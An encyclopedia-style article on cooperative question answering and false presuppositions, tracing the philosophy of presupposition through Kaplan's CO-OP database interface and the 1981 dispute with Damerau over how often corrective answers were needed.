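# Cooperative question answering and false presuppositions, from database interfaces to AI assistants

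## What a question takes for granted, and how early systems answered

Cooperative question answering is an area of computing research that aims to give people useful answers as well as correct ones. Much of it concerns questions that rest on a false assumption, such as asking who sponsors a project that does not exist. Researchers took up the problem in the late 1970s, while building programs that let people question a database in ordinary English, and have returned to it in the 2020s with language models.

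A made-up exchange in S. Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) shows the problem. A user asks a university's database which students got an F in the course CIS500 in the spring of 1977, and the system prints "Nil" (an empty list). The user asks whether anyone failed the course, and the system answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and it answers zero. The user finally thinks to ask whether the course ran that term, and the system answers no.

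All of those answers are true, but after the second, a reasonable person would believe that the whole class had passed, and the third makes no sense until the fourth explains it. Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, used the term "stonewalling" for giving literally correct answers that leave the user's mistake in place. On Kaplan's account, "Nil" is misleading as well as unhelpful. People in conversation normally correct each other's false assumptions, so a bare "none" implicitly confirms that the course took place. Letting users ask questions in English encourages them to expect the same conversational conventions from a machine.

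### Presuppositions and direct answers

The theory behind this began with statements. In 1905 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the sentence "The king of France is bald" is false, because it asserts, in part, that France has a king, and France has none. P. F. Strawson disagreed in 1950. He argued that a speaker who utters the sentence takes the king's existence for granted, and that if there is no king the sentence is neither true nor false.

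Strawson later softened his position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recounts. If someone says that an exhibition's visitors yesterday included the king of France, most of us are willing to call the statement false, because it is about the exhibition and the king is only a detail. The same seems to be true of questions. "No" is a passable answer when someone asks whether the king of France came to the exhibition, but when someone asks whether he is bald, "no" suggests that France has a king and that he isn't bald.

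A standard test for distinguishing a sentence's presuppositions from its other implications is to turn the sentence into a question and see which implications remain. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies both that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. The question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still implies that somebody stole them, but leaves the knave's guilt open. Because presuppositions remain when a sentence becomes a question, a question can convey a false claim that nobody has asserted.

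Logicians then worked out what this means for questions in general. Belnap (1969), in *Questions*, discussed the presuppositions of questions in connection with Strawson. Keenan and Hull (1973), in *The logical presuppositions of questions and answers*, defined a question's presuppositions in terms of question-answer pairs. Their example was "Did it surprise the professors that every student passed?" Anyone who answers yes or no accepts that every student passed.

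The definitions Kaplan drew on depend on the idea of a direct answer, a reply of the kind literally asked for, such as a name, a number, "yes" or "none". The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, wrote in 1976 that a direct answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer can be wrong. "Gerald Ford" is a direct answer to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", but the correct answer is Jimmy Carter. A presupposition of a question is a statement that must be true for any direct answer to be true. This question presupposes that the USA had exactly one President in 1978. Similarly, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. "The meeting did not take place" is an excellent reply, but most theorists don't count it as a direct answer because it rejects the choice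 the question offers.

Under this definition, "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because any day given as an answer implies that he does. But "Which students got an F in CIS500?" does not presuppose that the course ran, because one of its direct answers is "none", which is true even if the course never ran. The user plainly did assume that it ran, so Kaplan worked with a wider notion, presumption, which also includes whatever all but one of the direct answers imply.

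Linguists use the term "triggers" for words and constructions that carry presuppositions. The table lists the common ones. Its examples, some lightly reworded, come from *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021), a study of questions that question-answering systems could not answer.

| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Question word | Which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature? | Some philosopher advocated it |
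| "The" | When is the year of the cat in the Chinese zodiac? | The Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat |
| Factive verb (one that treats what follows as fact, such as "discover") | When did people discover that the sun rotates? | The sun rotates |
| Possessive | What do the colors on Ecuador's flag mean? | Ecuador has a flag |
| "When" clause | Were you walking when the murderer escaped from prison? | The murderer escaped from prison |

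The zodiac question has the same form as the harmless ones around it, but it wrongly assumes that the Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat (the Vietnamese zodiac has one). A trigger shows which assumption to check, but finding out whether the assumption is true takes knowledge of the world. Some triggers also cause much more trouble than others. Of 30 unverifiable presuppositions that Kim and colleagues found in a sample of real questions, 19 came from question words, 10 from "the" and one from a factive verb.

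### Why a true answer can mislead

The usual explanation of how "Nil" misleads goes back to Paul Grice, a British philosopher who set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice's cooperative principle is that people in a conversation assume that everyone will contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Four groups of maxims spell this out:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
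- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

People break these maxims all the time, but listeners still rely on them to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. If you hear that the knave stole most of the tarts, you conclude that a few are left, because a cooperative speaker who knew he had taken them all would have said so. The answer "nil" satisfies Quality but violates Quantity, since the system could have used its records to tell the user something they needed far more than a list of F grades. The user, assuming the system is cooperative, concludes that there was nothing else worth mentioning.

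Following Grice's approach, Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, treats presupposing as something people do, whereas Strawson had treated it as a property of sentences. To presuppose something is to take it to be common ground already, that is, part of the information that participants in a conversation treat as shared. More exactly, a proposition is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that, and so on.

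Speakers often presuppose things their listeners don't know, which saves a lot of explanation and usually causes no trouble. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting because she has promised to pick up her sister from the airport. Bob didn't know that Alice had a sister, but he adds this to what they both take as known without stopping her to ask. The philosopher David Lewis named this process "accommodation" in 1979. His rule was that if a remark requires a presupposition that is not yet in place, then within certain limits the presupposition comes into being.

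Stalnaker explains why Bob is right to accept that Alice has a sister. Bob can tell from her remark that she takes this to be common ground, and they both know that she is in a position to know whether it is true. So Bob believes her, and it becomes common ground. The reasoning fails if Alice has no such special knowledge.

Accommodation, or accepting what a question presupposes, often fails when the question is put to a reference source, because the person asking presumably knows less about the subject than the source does. Kim and colleagues report that in January 2021 the search engine Bing answered the question "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896". Curie did not discover uranium, and answering with any year implies that she did. Language models can make the same error in fluent paragraphs.

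Not every false presupposition calls for a correction. Stalnaker compares two cases. In one, Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks "how old is he?", and Bob would naturally correct her. In the other, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, when Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may well let it pass, since Alice mentioned the drink only to identify the man. Whether to correct the falsehood depends on whether it matters to what they are talking about. This rule is sensible for people but hard to program, because applying it requires knowing the purpose of the conversation.

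### From sentence to query to result

Natural-language interfaces to databases made all this a practical matter. A database of the 1970s stored its facts in coded tables, and retrieving them required writing a query in a formal language. The interface let people type a sentence instead and translated it into a query.

LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues built at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, answered questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes its three parts. A parser with a dictionary of about 3,500 words worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence. A semantic interpreter matched that structure against rules and produced a formal expression, which was also a small program. A retrieval component then ran the program on a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. For example,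 the question of whether sample S10046 contains the mineral olivine becomes `(TEST (CONTAIN S10046 OLIV))`, which prints yes or no when run. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminum as AL2O3 and the rocks as TYPEAS.

Woods later recalled in *The Right Tools* that LUNAR took live questions from lunar scientists at a conference in January 1971, six months after the project began. It answered 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips such as dictionary errors, and 10% because of real problems with parsing or interpretation. These figures slightly overstate LUNAR's ability, since the demonstration included only questions about the database's contents and left out comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle.

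Other teams extended the idea. *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) describes LADDER, which put several layers of software between the user and naval records held on many computers. According to *A Ladder User's Guide (Revised)*, LADDER planned a series of queries for each question, chose the machine to run each one and assembled the answer. The basic design has lasted, and *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of the field, still places a formal representation between the user's sentence and the database's own language.

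Such a design catches some faulty questions much more easily than others. Sparck Jones (1988), in *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, describes the usual stages, which are looking up the words, parsing the sentence, analysing its meaning and converting the result into a query. A misspelled word stops the process at the dictionary, and bad grammar stops it at the parser. A question with a false presupposition can pass every stage because it is good English and converts into a valid query. The query then returns zero rows, which looks exactly like a legitimate answer.

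LUNAR did catch one kind of failure. It treated "the" with a singular noun as an instruction to find the one object that fitted the description, and Woods notes that it reported a problem if there was no such unique object. According to Kaplan, most systems had no such check. Their designers thought of English as a convenient query language and assumed that a correct direct answer was cooperative enough.

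### What an empty result means

The answer "Nil" rests on a further assumption. The university's database has no record of anyone failing CIS500, and the system takes the missing record to mean that nobody failed, although no entry states this.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, formalized this habit as the closed-world assumption, under which anything that does not follow from what the database records counts as false. If the database DB does not prove a basic fact P(c), one adds "not P(c)" to it and answers questions from the enlarged set. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them.

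A small example shows why databases need something like this. There are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The records show that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, anyone would answer c and d. Ordinary logic gives no names, because the lack of a record that c or d teaches B doesn't prove that they don't. Under this open-world reading, a missing fact is unknown. To get the obvious answer, someone would have to enter eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

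Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption requires the database to contain complete knowledge of its subject, but he thought most applications could justify it. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a or b has some property, not which. Neither case can be proved, so the assumption treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up of plain facts and simple if-then rules, a description that fits many ordinary databases.

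For CIS500, the assumption supports "no F grades", "no passes" and "no such course that term" equally, because the database has no record of any of them. A system that stonewalled the user could therefore have corrected the mistake, but its designers had programmed it only to answer the query as typed. Such a correction can be wrong if the records are incomplete. If the course ran but a clerk has not yet entered the spring timetable, the answer "the course did not run" is false, and a user who accepts it gives up a true belief.

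## The CO-OP system and the corrective answer (1977–1982)

CO-OP was Kaplan's attempt to build a database interface that did not stonewall. It took a question in English and searched an ordinary database. When the search found nothing, it looked for a false assumption that would explain why. The work began at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1977, Aravind Joshi, Kaplan and Ronald Lee published a paper there on "approximate responses" from a query system, and Lee wrote a working paper, *Informative Failure in Database Queries*. Kaplan set out the theory and a pilot version in 1978. *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan 1982) presented the system in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

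The program had to recognise when a direct answer would mislead and then work out a better reply. Kaplan wanted it to do both without anyone having to encode a lot of knowledge about the database's subject.

### Leaving a choice of answers

The theory starts from the conversational convention that a questioner should leave the other person a choice of direct answers. When asking, the questioner must think that more than one direct answer could be correct, because otherwise there is no reason to ask. Kaplan limits this convention to cooperative conversations in which people mean their questions literally and want a correct, direct reply, so it doesn't apply to a teacher testing a pupil.

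The question of which day John has his weekly piano lesson presupposes that he takes weekly lessons. Someone who believed he took none would have to think every direct answer wrong, and would break the convention by asking. A listener can therefore infer that the questioner finds the lessons "assumable", Kaplan's term for an assumption that the questioner does not believe to be false.

Logicians usually require a question's presupposition to follow from the denial of each direct answer as well as from the answer itself, so that no answer can be true or false unless the presupposition holds. Kaplan dropped the requirement about denials because a false answer is uncooperative anyway.

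The same reasoning also applies to beliefs that a question does not presuppose. "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" does not presuppose that hard liquor was available, because the answer "three" implies that it was but "zero" does not. Yet anyone who believed there was none could infer that the answer was zero, and would have no reason to ask. Similarly, "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" does not presuppose that Sandy took the exams, since "no" is true if Sandy never did. But someone who believed that Sandy hadn't taken them could already infer that the answer was no.

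In both cases, a false belief about the background leaves only one possible answer, so the question still offers no choice. Kaplan therefore defined a presumption as something that all, or all but one, of a question's direct answers imply. When a presupposition is false, no direct answer can be correct. When any other presumption is false, the only correct answer is the one that doesn't imply it.

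The convention shows only that someone who asks whether Sandy passed doesn't believe that Sandy missed the exams. The questioner may have no idea whether Sandy took them, although Kaplan goes on to write of users' mistaken beliefs. The difference matters little in practice, because a questioner with no opinion also learns something from hearing that Sandy never took the exams.

The breadth of the definition causes more difficulty. A yes-or-no question has two direct answers, so anything that either implies counts as a presumption. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" therefore presumes both that Sandy passed and that Sandy did not. A sincere questioner must regard both as possible, but one must be false, and correcting it is the same as answering the question. A program needs a way to find the presumptions whose denial gives the user more information than the direct answer. Kaplan acknowledged that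 although the definition described how people converse, it gave no reasonable method for computing what a particular question presumes.

### Correcting the mistake

Suppose a customer asks a store clerk, "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?", and no department sells knives. The answer "None" is correct but, like "Nil" in the exchange about CIS500, it implicitly confirms the customer's belief that some department sells knives, and the customer may go looking for knives.

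Kaplan preferred the reply "No departments sell knives", which he called a corrective indirect response. It is indirect because it is not one of the direct answers, and corrective because it denies what the customer presumed. The customer can work out the direct answer, "none", from the correction, but not the correction from "none". If no department sells knives, then no department sells both knives and sharpeners.

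A system that gives only direct answers can therefore fail in two ways. If a question's presupposition is false, no direct answer is correct, so anything the system prints is meaningless. The system can still answer correctly when only a wider presumption is false, but it then stonewalls by leaving that presumption uncorrected.

### A question as a graph

Kathleen McKeown, a graduate student at Pennsylvania, wrote the part of CO-OP that restated users' questions. McKeown (1980), *Paraphrasing Using Given and New Information in a Question-Answer System*, describes how the program processed a question. CO-OP first reduced words to their root forms, then parsed the sentence into a graph. It restated the question in English so that the user could catch a misreading, translated the graph into a formal query and searched the database. It printed whatever the search found, but if the result was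 negative, a control program checked the question's assumptions.

The graph records the structure of the sentence. Each node is a set of things that the user has mentioned, and each link is a relation between two sets. Kaplan's main example, "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", produces four nodes in a chain:

`students —got— Fs —in— courses — Linguistics`

The sets "Fs" and "Linguistics" each have a single member, a grade and a department respectively, which the user assumes is in the database. To answer the question, CO-OP in effect looks up the members of all four sets and keeps only the combinations that satisfy every relation. The result is a table of students, grades, departments and courses. Every row has the same grade and department, so the program prints only the students with their courses.

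If the table is empty, CO-OP examines the parts of the graph. Kaplan's central observation was that every connected part is itself a query, and that the user presumes this query would return something. A part is connected if every node in it can be reached from every other by links that stay within the part. "Courses" and "Linguistics" form a connected part, which is a query for linguistics courses. "Students" and "courses" do not form one, because the only route between them passes through "Fs".

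A chain of four nodes has ten connected parts: four single nodes, three pairs, two triples and the whole chain. The whole chain is the original question, so denying it means answering "none". That leaves nine smaller parts to test. Each fits the definition of a presumption, because every answer except "none" names a student and so implies that the part is not empty.

Suppose that the university has a linguistics department but no linguistics courses, and that some students have failed courses in other subjects. The table gives Kaplan's reply for each part and what a search for that part would find in this case.

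| Part of the graph | Reply if the part is empty | Search result here |
|---|---|---|
| students | "I don't know of any students." | Something found |
| Fs | "I don't know of any Fs." | Something found |
| courses | "I don't know of any courses." | Something found |
| Linguistics | "I don't know of any Linguistics." | Something found |
| students, Fs | "I don't know of any students that got Fs." | Something found |
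| Fs, courses | "I don't know of any Fs in courses." | Something found |
| courses, Linguistics | "I don't know of any Linguistics courses." | Empty |
| students, Fs, courses | "I don't know of any students that got Fs in courses." | Something found |
| Fs, courses, Linguistics | "I don't know of any Fs in linguistics courses." | Empty |

Two parts are empty, so two of the replies would be true. But telling the user that there are no Fs in linguistics courses would be stonewalling again, because it suggests that the courses ran and everyone passed. CO-OP instead reports an empty part that has no smaller empty part inside it. The pair "courses, Linguistics" lies inside the triple "Fs, courses, Linguistics" and explains why the triple is empty, so the program prints "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

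If the courses did run and nobody failed, the pair is not empty and the triple becomes the smallest empty part. The system then replies, "I don't know of any Fs in linguistics courses." This is almost the same as answering "none", but it also suggests that linguistics courses exist, which is true in this case. The user can tell the two situations apart, whereas "Nil" would have been the answer to both.

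A query can have more than one smallest failing part. If the university offers no linguistics courses and no student has ever got an F, then "courses, Linguistics" and "students, Fs" both return nothing, and neither contains the other. Kaplan's rule picks out both. Later researchers developed a theory of these minimal failing subqueries and of how much computation it takes to find them.

The method added little overhead to the system. CO-OP tested the parts with the same procedure it used for ordinary queries, and worded the correction with the component that already restated questions. The only new piece was a small program to list the parts of a graph. This ran only after an empty result, so successful questions took no longer than before, though a failed one could require many more searches. A chain of n nodes has n(n + 1)/2 − 1 parts to test, or nine for four nodes and 20 for six, and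 a graph with branches has more.

### Stating the assumptions before the search

McKeown's component used the same graph to restate users' questions, showing them some of their assumptions before CO-OP searched the database. For a question about which users work on NASA-sponsored projects in oceanography, the restatement begins "Assuming that there are projects in oceanography", adds in brackets that NASA sponsors those projects, and ends by asking which users work on them.

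The main purpose of restating the question was to catch misreadings before a search that might take a long time. McKeown's *Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* gives the example "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?" The date could belong to the books or to the computers, and the restatement shows which reading the program has chosen. To build it, the program separates what the user wants to find out from what the user assumes is true of the database, and puts those assumptions into the "assuming" clause.

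The "assuming" clause does not list everything the user takes for granted. When a user asks which division of the computing facility works on certain projects, the program puts the projects in that clause but the facility in a separate sentence, "Look for a division of the computing facility." McKeown noted that this phrase also carries a presupposition, but judged it more important to show what the user was looking for. CO-OP has not checked any of the assumptions at this stage, so a user who wrongly believes that there are oceanography projects will probably agree with the restatement and tell the program to go ahead. CO-OP corrects the mistake after the search, by printing "I don't know of any projects in oceanography."

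### A session with a working database

Kaplan demonstrated the pilot version on a database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, kept mainly for accounting. It recorded the center's computer users, their projects and the sponsors of their research. In the printed session, which is edited from a real one, the user is an invented head of a computer science department who is looking for research money and wrongly believes that some is available for work on mass storage.

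The user first asks, "Who sponsors active projects in mass storage?" CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage." The reply leaves out "active", so the user knows there is no point in asking about finished projects.

The user tries a broader question, "Who sponsors research in computer science?", and CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of anyone who does. Kaplan counts this as a correction too, but it covers the whole question and so tells the user little more than "nobody" would. It still differs usefully from the reply about mass storage, where the projects were missing rather than the sponsors.

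The user then asks for a list of the database's research areas and picks out two, data processing (area 6) and numerical methods (area 12). When the user asks who sponsors projects in area 6, CO-OP lists the sponsors, along with their projects and the name of the area. It includes the name because the user typed only the number, and the program keeps no record that it has just printed the names.

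NASA Headquarters looks like the most promising sponsor, so the user asks, "What is sponsored in numerical methods by Nasa Headquarters?" The search finds nothing with that combination of sponsor and subject, and this time the check finds no false assumption to correct. CO-OP gives the negative answer, then adds, "But you might be interested in anything that Nasa Headquarters sponsors", followed by a list.

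Kaplan called this addition a suggestive indirect response. It drops one condition of the question, the subject, and keeps the other, the sponsor. Dropping the sponsor instead would have listed every sponsor of work in numerical methods, which might have been more useful to someone seeking funding in that field. Which condition to drop depends on what the user wants, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal that. In the session, the user finds the listed projects unpromising but decides to contact NASA anyway.

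The last question is "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?" Each project has its own contact, so CO-OP prints every contact and the corresponding project, without mentioning the user's assumption that there is only one.

### Inference from wording

CO-OP could do all this with no information about universities or atmospheric research beyond its dictionary and the database. Kaplan explained this by distinguishing two kinds of inference. One kind, domain-driven inference, relies on knowledge of the subject. To understand someone who says "I bought a briefcase yesterday, and today the handle broke off", a listener has to know that briefcases have handles. Many artificial intelligence researchers were then trying to give programs such knowledge. The work was slow, and when a program failed, it was hard to tell whether its method was wrong or it just lacked a fact.

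A language-driven inference relies on how someone has described a thing. In a story Kaplan uses as an example, John, who is "pretty crazy", goes to the restaurant Sardi's, sits down, examines the menu, orders a steak, gets up and leaves. People who tell stories about restaurants often leave out the eating, so a program that used its knowledge of restaurants to fill the gap would conclude that John ate a steak. Human readers conclude that he didn't, because a storyteller who included a detail like the menu would also have mentioned the meal.

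A program can draw some inferences either from general knowledge or from the wording of a sentence. Given "John doesn't know that the Beatles broke up", it could infer that the Beatles broke up from the general rule that people can only fail to know things that are true. Alternatively, its dictionary entry for "know" could record that whatever follows the verb is true, and the program could add the break-up to its facts immediately. Kaplan granted that nobody could reasonably say the second program understands the sentence, but it reaches the same conclusion with much less machinery. The wording also limits how many conclusions the program draws, whereas a program that reasons from general knowledge can go on drawing them indefinitely.

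CO-OP's corrections are language-driven. The program tests whether there are any linguistics courses because the user's sentence links those two words. It has no knowledge that a course must exist before a student can fail it. A differently worded question would produce a different graph, and perhaps a different correction. Kaplan considered this an advantage because the reply would always be in terms the user understood.

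This made the system easier to move from one database to another. According to McKeown, only the dictionary and the schema (a description of the database's structure) contained information about a particular subject, so nothing else had to change. Kaplan's *Designing a Portable Natural Language Database Query System* (1984) describes the effort of installing such systems for each new database as a barrier to their acceptance. Much of that effort went into encoding knowledge about the subject.

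Because CO-OP infers presumptions from a question's wording alone, it cannot detect some of those that Kaplan used to introduce the theory. Suppose that a user asks whether Sandy passed the prelims, but Sandy never took them. The database contains both Sandy and the prelims, so neither part of the question returns an empty result. The question doesn't mention taking the prelims, so a program would need to know that people can only pass exams they have taken. CO-OP's method would therefore produce a plain negative answer without correcting the user's belief that Sandy took the prelims. Kaplan claimed only that wording alone could reveal "a significant class of presumptions".

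### What the method misses

CO-OP mainly checks whether sets have any members, but users can be wrong about other things too. Paris's survey of question-answering programs, *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, gives the example "Which undergraduates teach courses?" If the university does not allow undergraduates to teach, the reply "I don't know of any undergraduates that teach courses" is true but misleading, because it suggests that they could teach but aren't doing so this semester. An empty table does not distinguish the two cases. In *Failures in Natural Language Systems*, Mays addressed this kind of mistake, which depends on the database's structure rather than its contents.

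The check also runs only after a negative result, so a false assumption goes unnoticed if the search returns something. For example, a user might ask a database which students did not fail a course that never ran. If the system treats missing records as false, it will list every student in the university. Because this answer is not empty, it would not trigger a check like CO-OP's, and the user would come away believing that the course had taken place and that no student had failed it.

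The question about the NASA contact is a milder case, in which "the" presupposes exactly one contact. LUNAR would have treated the lack of a unique contact as a problem, while Kaplan described the wording as sloppy reference that CO-OP tolerates. Tolerance seems the better policy here, since the printed list shows the user that there are several contacts and a separate correction would add nothing.

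Another limit is that every link in the graph joins exactly two sets. In "Which programmers worked on oceanography projects in 1972?", the date most naturally describes when the programmers did the work. But the graph has to attach it to one of the sets, and McKeown's restatement of this question would begin "Assuming that there were oceanography projects in 1972". McKeown considered this adequate for CO-OP's purposes. But if the database dated a project by the year it began, and the programmers joined it in a later year, the program might wrongly deny that there were any oceanography projects in 1972, because it had searched only for projects that began that year.

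Even when the program has understood the question, its records may be incomplete, and the wording of the correction allows for this. In the store example, the human clerk says flatly that no departments sell knives, whereas CO-OP always prints "I don't know of any". This is accurate even if a record is missing, because it describes only what the system has found. But it does not tell users how complete the records are, and someone who trusts the database will probably take it to mean that there are none.

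The printed session showed that the method worked on a database in everyday use, but the user was invented. Kaplan expected real users to make incorrect presumptions "frequently", because most databases are complicated and their users would often be new to them. The 1978 paper gives no figures to support this, and other researchers soon disputed how often such corrections were needed.

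## The dispute over how often correction was needed (1981)

The first count of how often real users needed such corrections was discouraging. It came from Fred Damerau, who worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center on a competing system, the Transformational Question Answering system (TQA), which also let people question a database in English. In *A Note on the Utility of Computing Inferences*, Damerau (1981) went through a year's log of users' questions and found that a check like CO-OP's would have helped with six out of 788.

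The users were the city planners of White Plains, near the research center. Damerau's *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* describes a department of five professionals whose file listed the owner, address, use and taxes of each of the city's 10,000 or so parcels of land. Before TQA, the city's computing center had to write a special program to answer any unusual question, which took so long that the planners seldom asked. During the 1974 gasoline shortage, they searched the file by hand for every gas station so that police could direct traffic there. With TQA they could type "Where are the churches on North Street?" or "What properties does Longo own?"

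### Counting the cases

Users typed 788 queries in 1978, and 61 of them got the reply "Nothing in the data base". Damerau found that 257 queries, about a third, carried presuppositions or presumptions of the kind Kaplan and Joshi had discussed, and that 11 of these were among the queries with empty answers.

Damerau then excluded assumptions that users would rarely get wrong. A White Plains planner was unlikely to ask about a street or neighborhood association that didn't exist, but could easily be mistaken about an address or an owner's name. This left 61 queries with an assumption that might reasonably be false, and six of them had received an empty answer.

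| | All queries | Queries with an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 788 | 61 |
| Carried a checkable assumption | 257 | 11 |
| Carried one that users might well get wrong | 61 | 6 |

There were 61 queries with empty answers and, by coincidence, 61 with a doubtful assumption. Only six queries were in both groups.

Damerau concluded that the check would have improved fewer than 1% of the answers. That is the right figure for deciding what to build next, but it understates how often the problem arises when a user gets an empty answer. Of the 61 empty answers, 11 (18%) came from queries with a checkable assumption, and six (10%) from queries with a doubtful one. The 788 queries also include many that never produced an answer, because TQA could not parse them or the machine crashed. Only 513 got a reply from the database, and the six queries with a doubtful assumption are 1.2% of those.

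The check could have improved at most six answers, since Damerau did not report whether the assumption was false in each case. For example, if a user asked about large houses at an address that existed, and the house there was small, "Nothing in the data base" was a good answer.

### What the empty answers were about

Damerau's operating statistics give some idea of what went wrong in the other cases. Most of the empty answers were correct, and many came from questions about people who owned no property or about addresses that did not exist.

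This sounds like the sort of mistake that Kaplan had in mind, so it is odd that Damerau counted so few. A likely reason is that the questions were short. "What properties does Longo own?" has only one condition. If Longo owns nothing, the user already learns this from the reply "Nothing in the data base", and the question has no smaller part for a program to deny. CO-OP's method is most useful when a question combines several conditions and the user can't tell which one failed.

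Some of the empty answers came from errors in TQA. A bug in the grammar gave two queries in January four interpretations each, all of which returned empty answers. This may account for eight of that month's 12 empty answers. Another problem was that TQA stored "gas station" as a single word, GAS_STATION, and sometimes displayed it that way. Users tended to copy what the system printed, so they began typing "Gas Station" with capitals. TQA interpreted this as a proper name and searched for land belonging to an owner called Gas Station.

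A corrective answer would have been useful here, even though the user had made no false assumption. "I don't know of any owner named Gas Station" shows at once that the program misread the question, whereas "Nothing in the data base" suggests that White Plains has no gas stations. Damerau did not count this benefit, because he considered only assumptions the user might have got wrong.

### Joshi and Kaplan's reply

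In a reply that the journal printed after Damerau's note, Joshi and Kaplan called the note reasonable but warned against generalizing from one system in one office. For them the important number was the 257, because it meant that a third of real questions carried assumptions that a program could work out from the wording alone. The share of those assumptions that turned out to be false would depend on the database and its users.

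They also asked for examples of the queries that Damerau had classed as presuming nothing. The request is fair because Kaplan's definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a question that presumes nothing. One of the sample questions from White Plains, "Who owns the parcels in subplanning area 7.60?", presumes at least that the area contains parcels. Without knowing how Damerau sorted the questions, nobody can tell whether another reader would also have arrived at 257.

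Joshi and Kaplan guessed that so few assumptions had failed because the users knew their database thoroughly. Damerau confirmed this in a rejoinder. The planners had worked with these files for years, had printed copies of them, and often knew the numerical codes by heart. Kaplan's theory was meant for casual users, who typically know little about what a database contains, so the White Plains planners were a poor test of it.

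Damerau's colleague Petrick, in *Field Testing the Transformational Question Answering (TQA) System*, gives a more mixed picture. Some users knew well what kind of data the database held, some knew a little, and some knew nothing or had false expectations. One of them asked "Who killed Cock Robin?" The two accounts are compatible if Damerau was thinking mainly of the planner who ran the system each day, since that person asked more than half of the questions.

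The monthly figures weakly suggest that less experienced users got empty results more often. Student interns used TQA between June and August, sometimes just to play with it. In July and August, 18 of 118 queries (15%) returned no results, compared with 43 of 670 (6%) in the rest of the year. But the interns were also there in June, when only two of 114 queries returned no results, and the log usually doesn't show who typed a question.

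Joshi and Kaplan's strongest objection was that a count of misleading answers doesn't measure how harmful each one is. They imagined someone asking, "Do any of the parcels in the unincorporated county owned by large businesses pay property taxes?" If there were no such parcels, a system might answer "no", and the user would conclude that large businesses were escaping tax. Joshi and Kaplan foresaw lawsuits, investigations and outraged citizens, which would make even one such answer unacceptable to some organizations.

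Damerau replied that users who know their data check strange answers, and that they would probably respond to a "no" to this question by asking how many such parcels there were. That seems right for the tax example, where the answer is startling, but it is less reassuring when the misleading answer is what the user expected. A department head who hopes that nobody failed CIS500 has no reason to question an empty list of F grades.

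### The cost of checking

Damerau had also argued that a check would be expensive to build and would need extra searches of the database. Joshi and Kaplan answered that CO-OP searched again only after an empty answer, which at White Plains would have meant 61 times in a year. They added that LADDER, the interface to naval records, had a form of the check that was efficient enough to run on every question, as a by-product of answering, with no real difference in performance. INTELLECT, a commercial product formerly called ROBOT, and REL, a system at Caltech, had adopted presumption checking too.

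Damerau asked how a program could do this without extra searches. It must either run them when something goes wrong, as CO-OP did, or run them for every question so that the results are ready if needed.

Joshi and Kaplan gave no details of LADDER's method, but the way TQA works suggests how a program could make a partial check without extra searches. In Damerau's example, a user asks for the gas stations in traffic zone 579. TQA first retrieves the parcels that are gas stations in that zone, then retrieves their addresses. If the first search finds nothing, TQA can already report that no gas stations matched, rather than that their addresses are missing. But the first search combines two conditions, so TQA would need another search to determine whether the city has no gas stations at all or just none in that zone.

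A system that answers in steps therefore makes some checks in the course of answering but must do extra work for the rest. This fits with Joshi and Kaplan's concession in their reply that the versions in other systems were generally much more efficient than CO-OP's but tested a somewhat narrower class of presumptions.

The extra searches would probably not have slowed TQA much anyway. According to Damerau's own timings, a typical query used about ten seconds of computer time. Grammatical analysis took about eight of those seconds, and searching the database took little time. The exceptions were questions that needed a lot of data, which Petrick says could take up to a minute.

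Damerau's better argument was about programmers' time. He wrote in the rejoinder that even if checking took no computer time, the team had many other things to add first. The log supports this. TQA failed to parse 147 queries and met an unknown word 119 times, compared with six doubtful cases. The team could also make progress on these more common problems. When it reran the year's failed queries on the May 1979 version, the system handled a little over 60% correctly.

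However, when TQA could not parse a question, the user knew it and could try again. Petrick reports that users who rephrased a failed question usually succeeded within three attempts. A user who gets a misleading answer doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to rephrase. One unnoticed false belief about who pays tax could easily do more harm than dozens of failed parses. The users themselves told the team that they would rather have more of their files on the computer, such as the records of the zoning appeals board, than have TQA understand English better.

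### False assumptions behind ordinary answers

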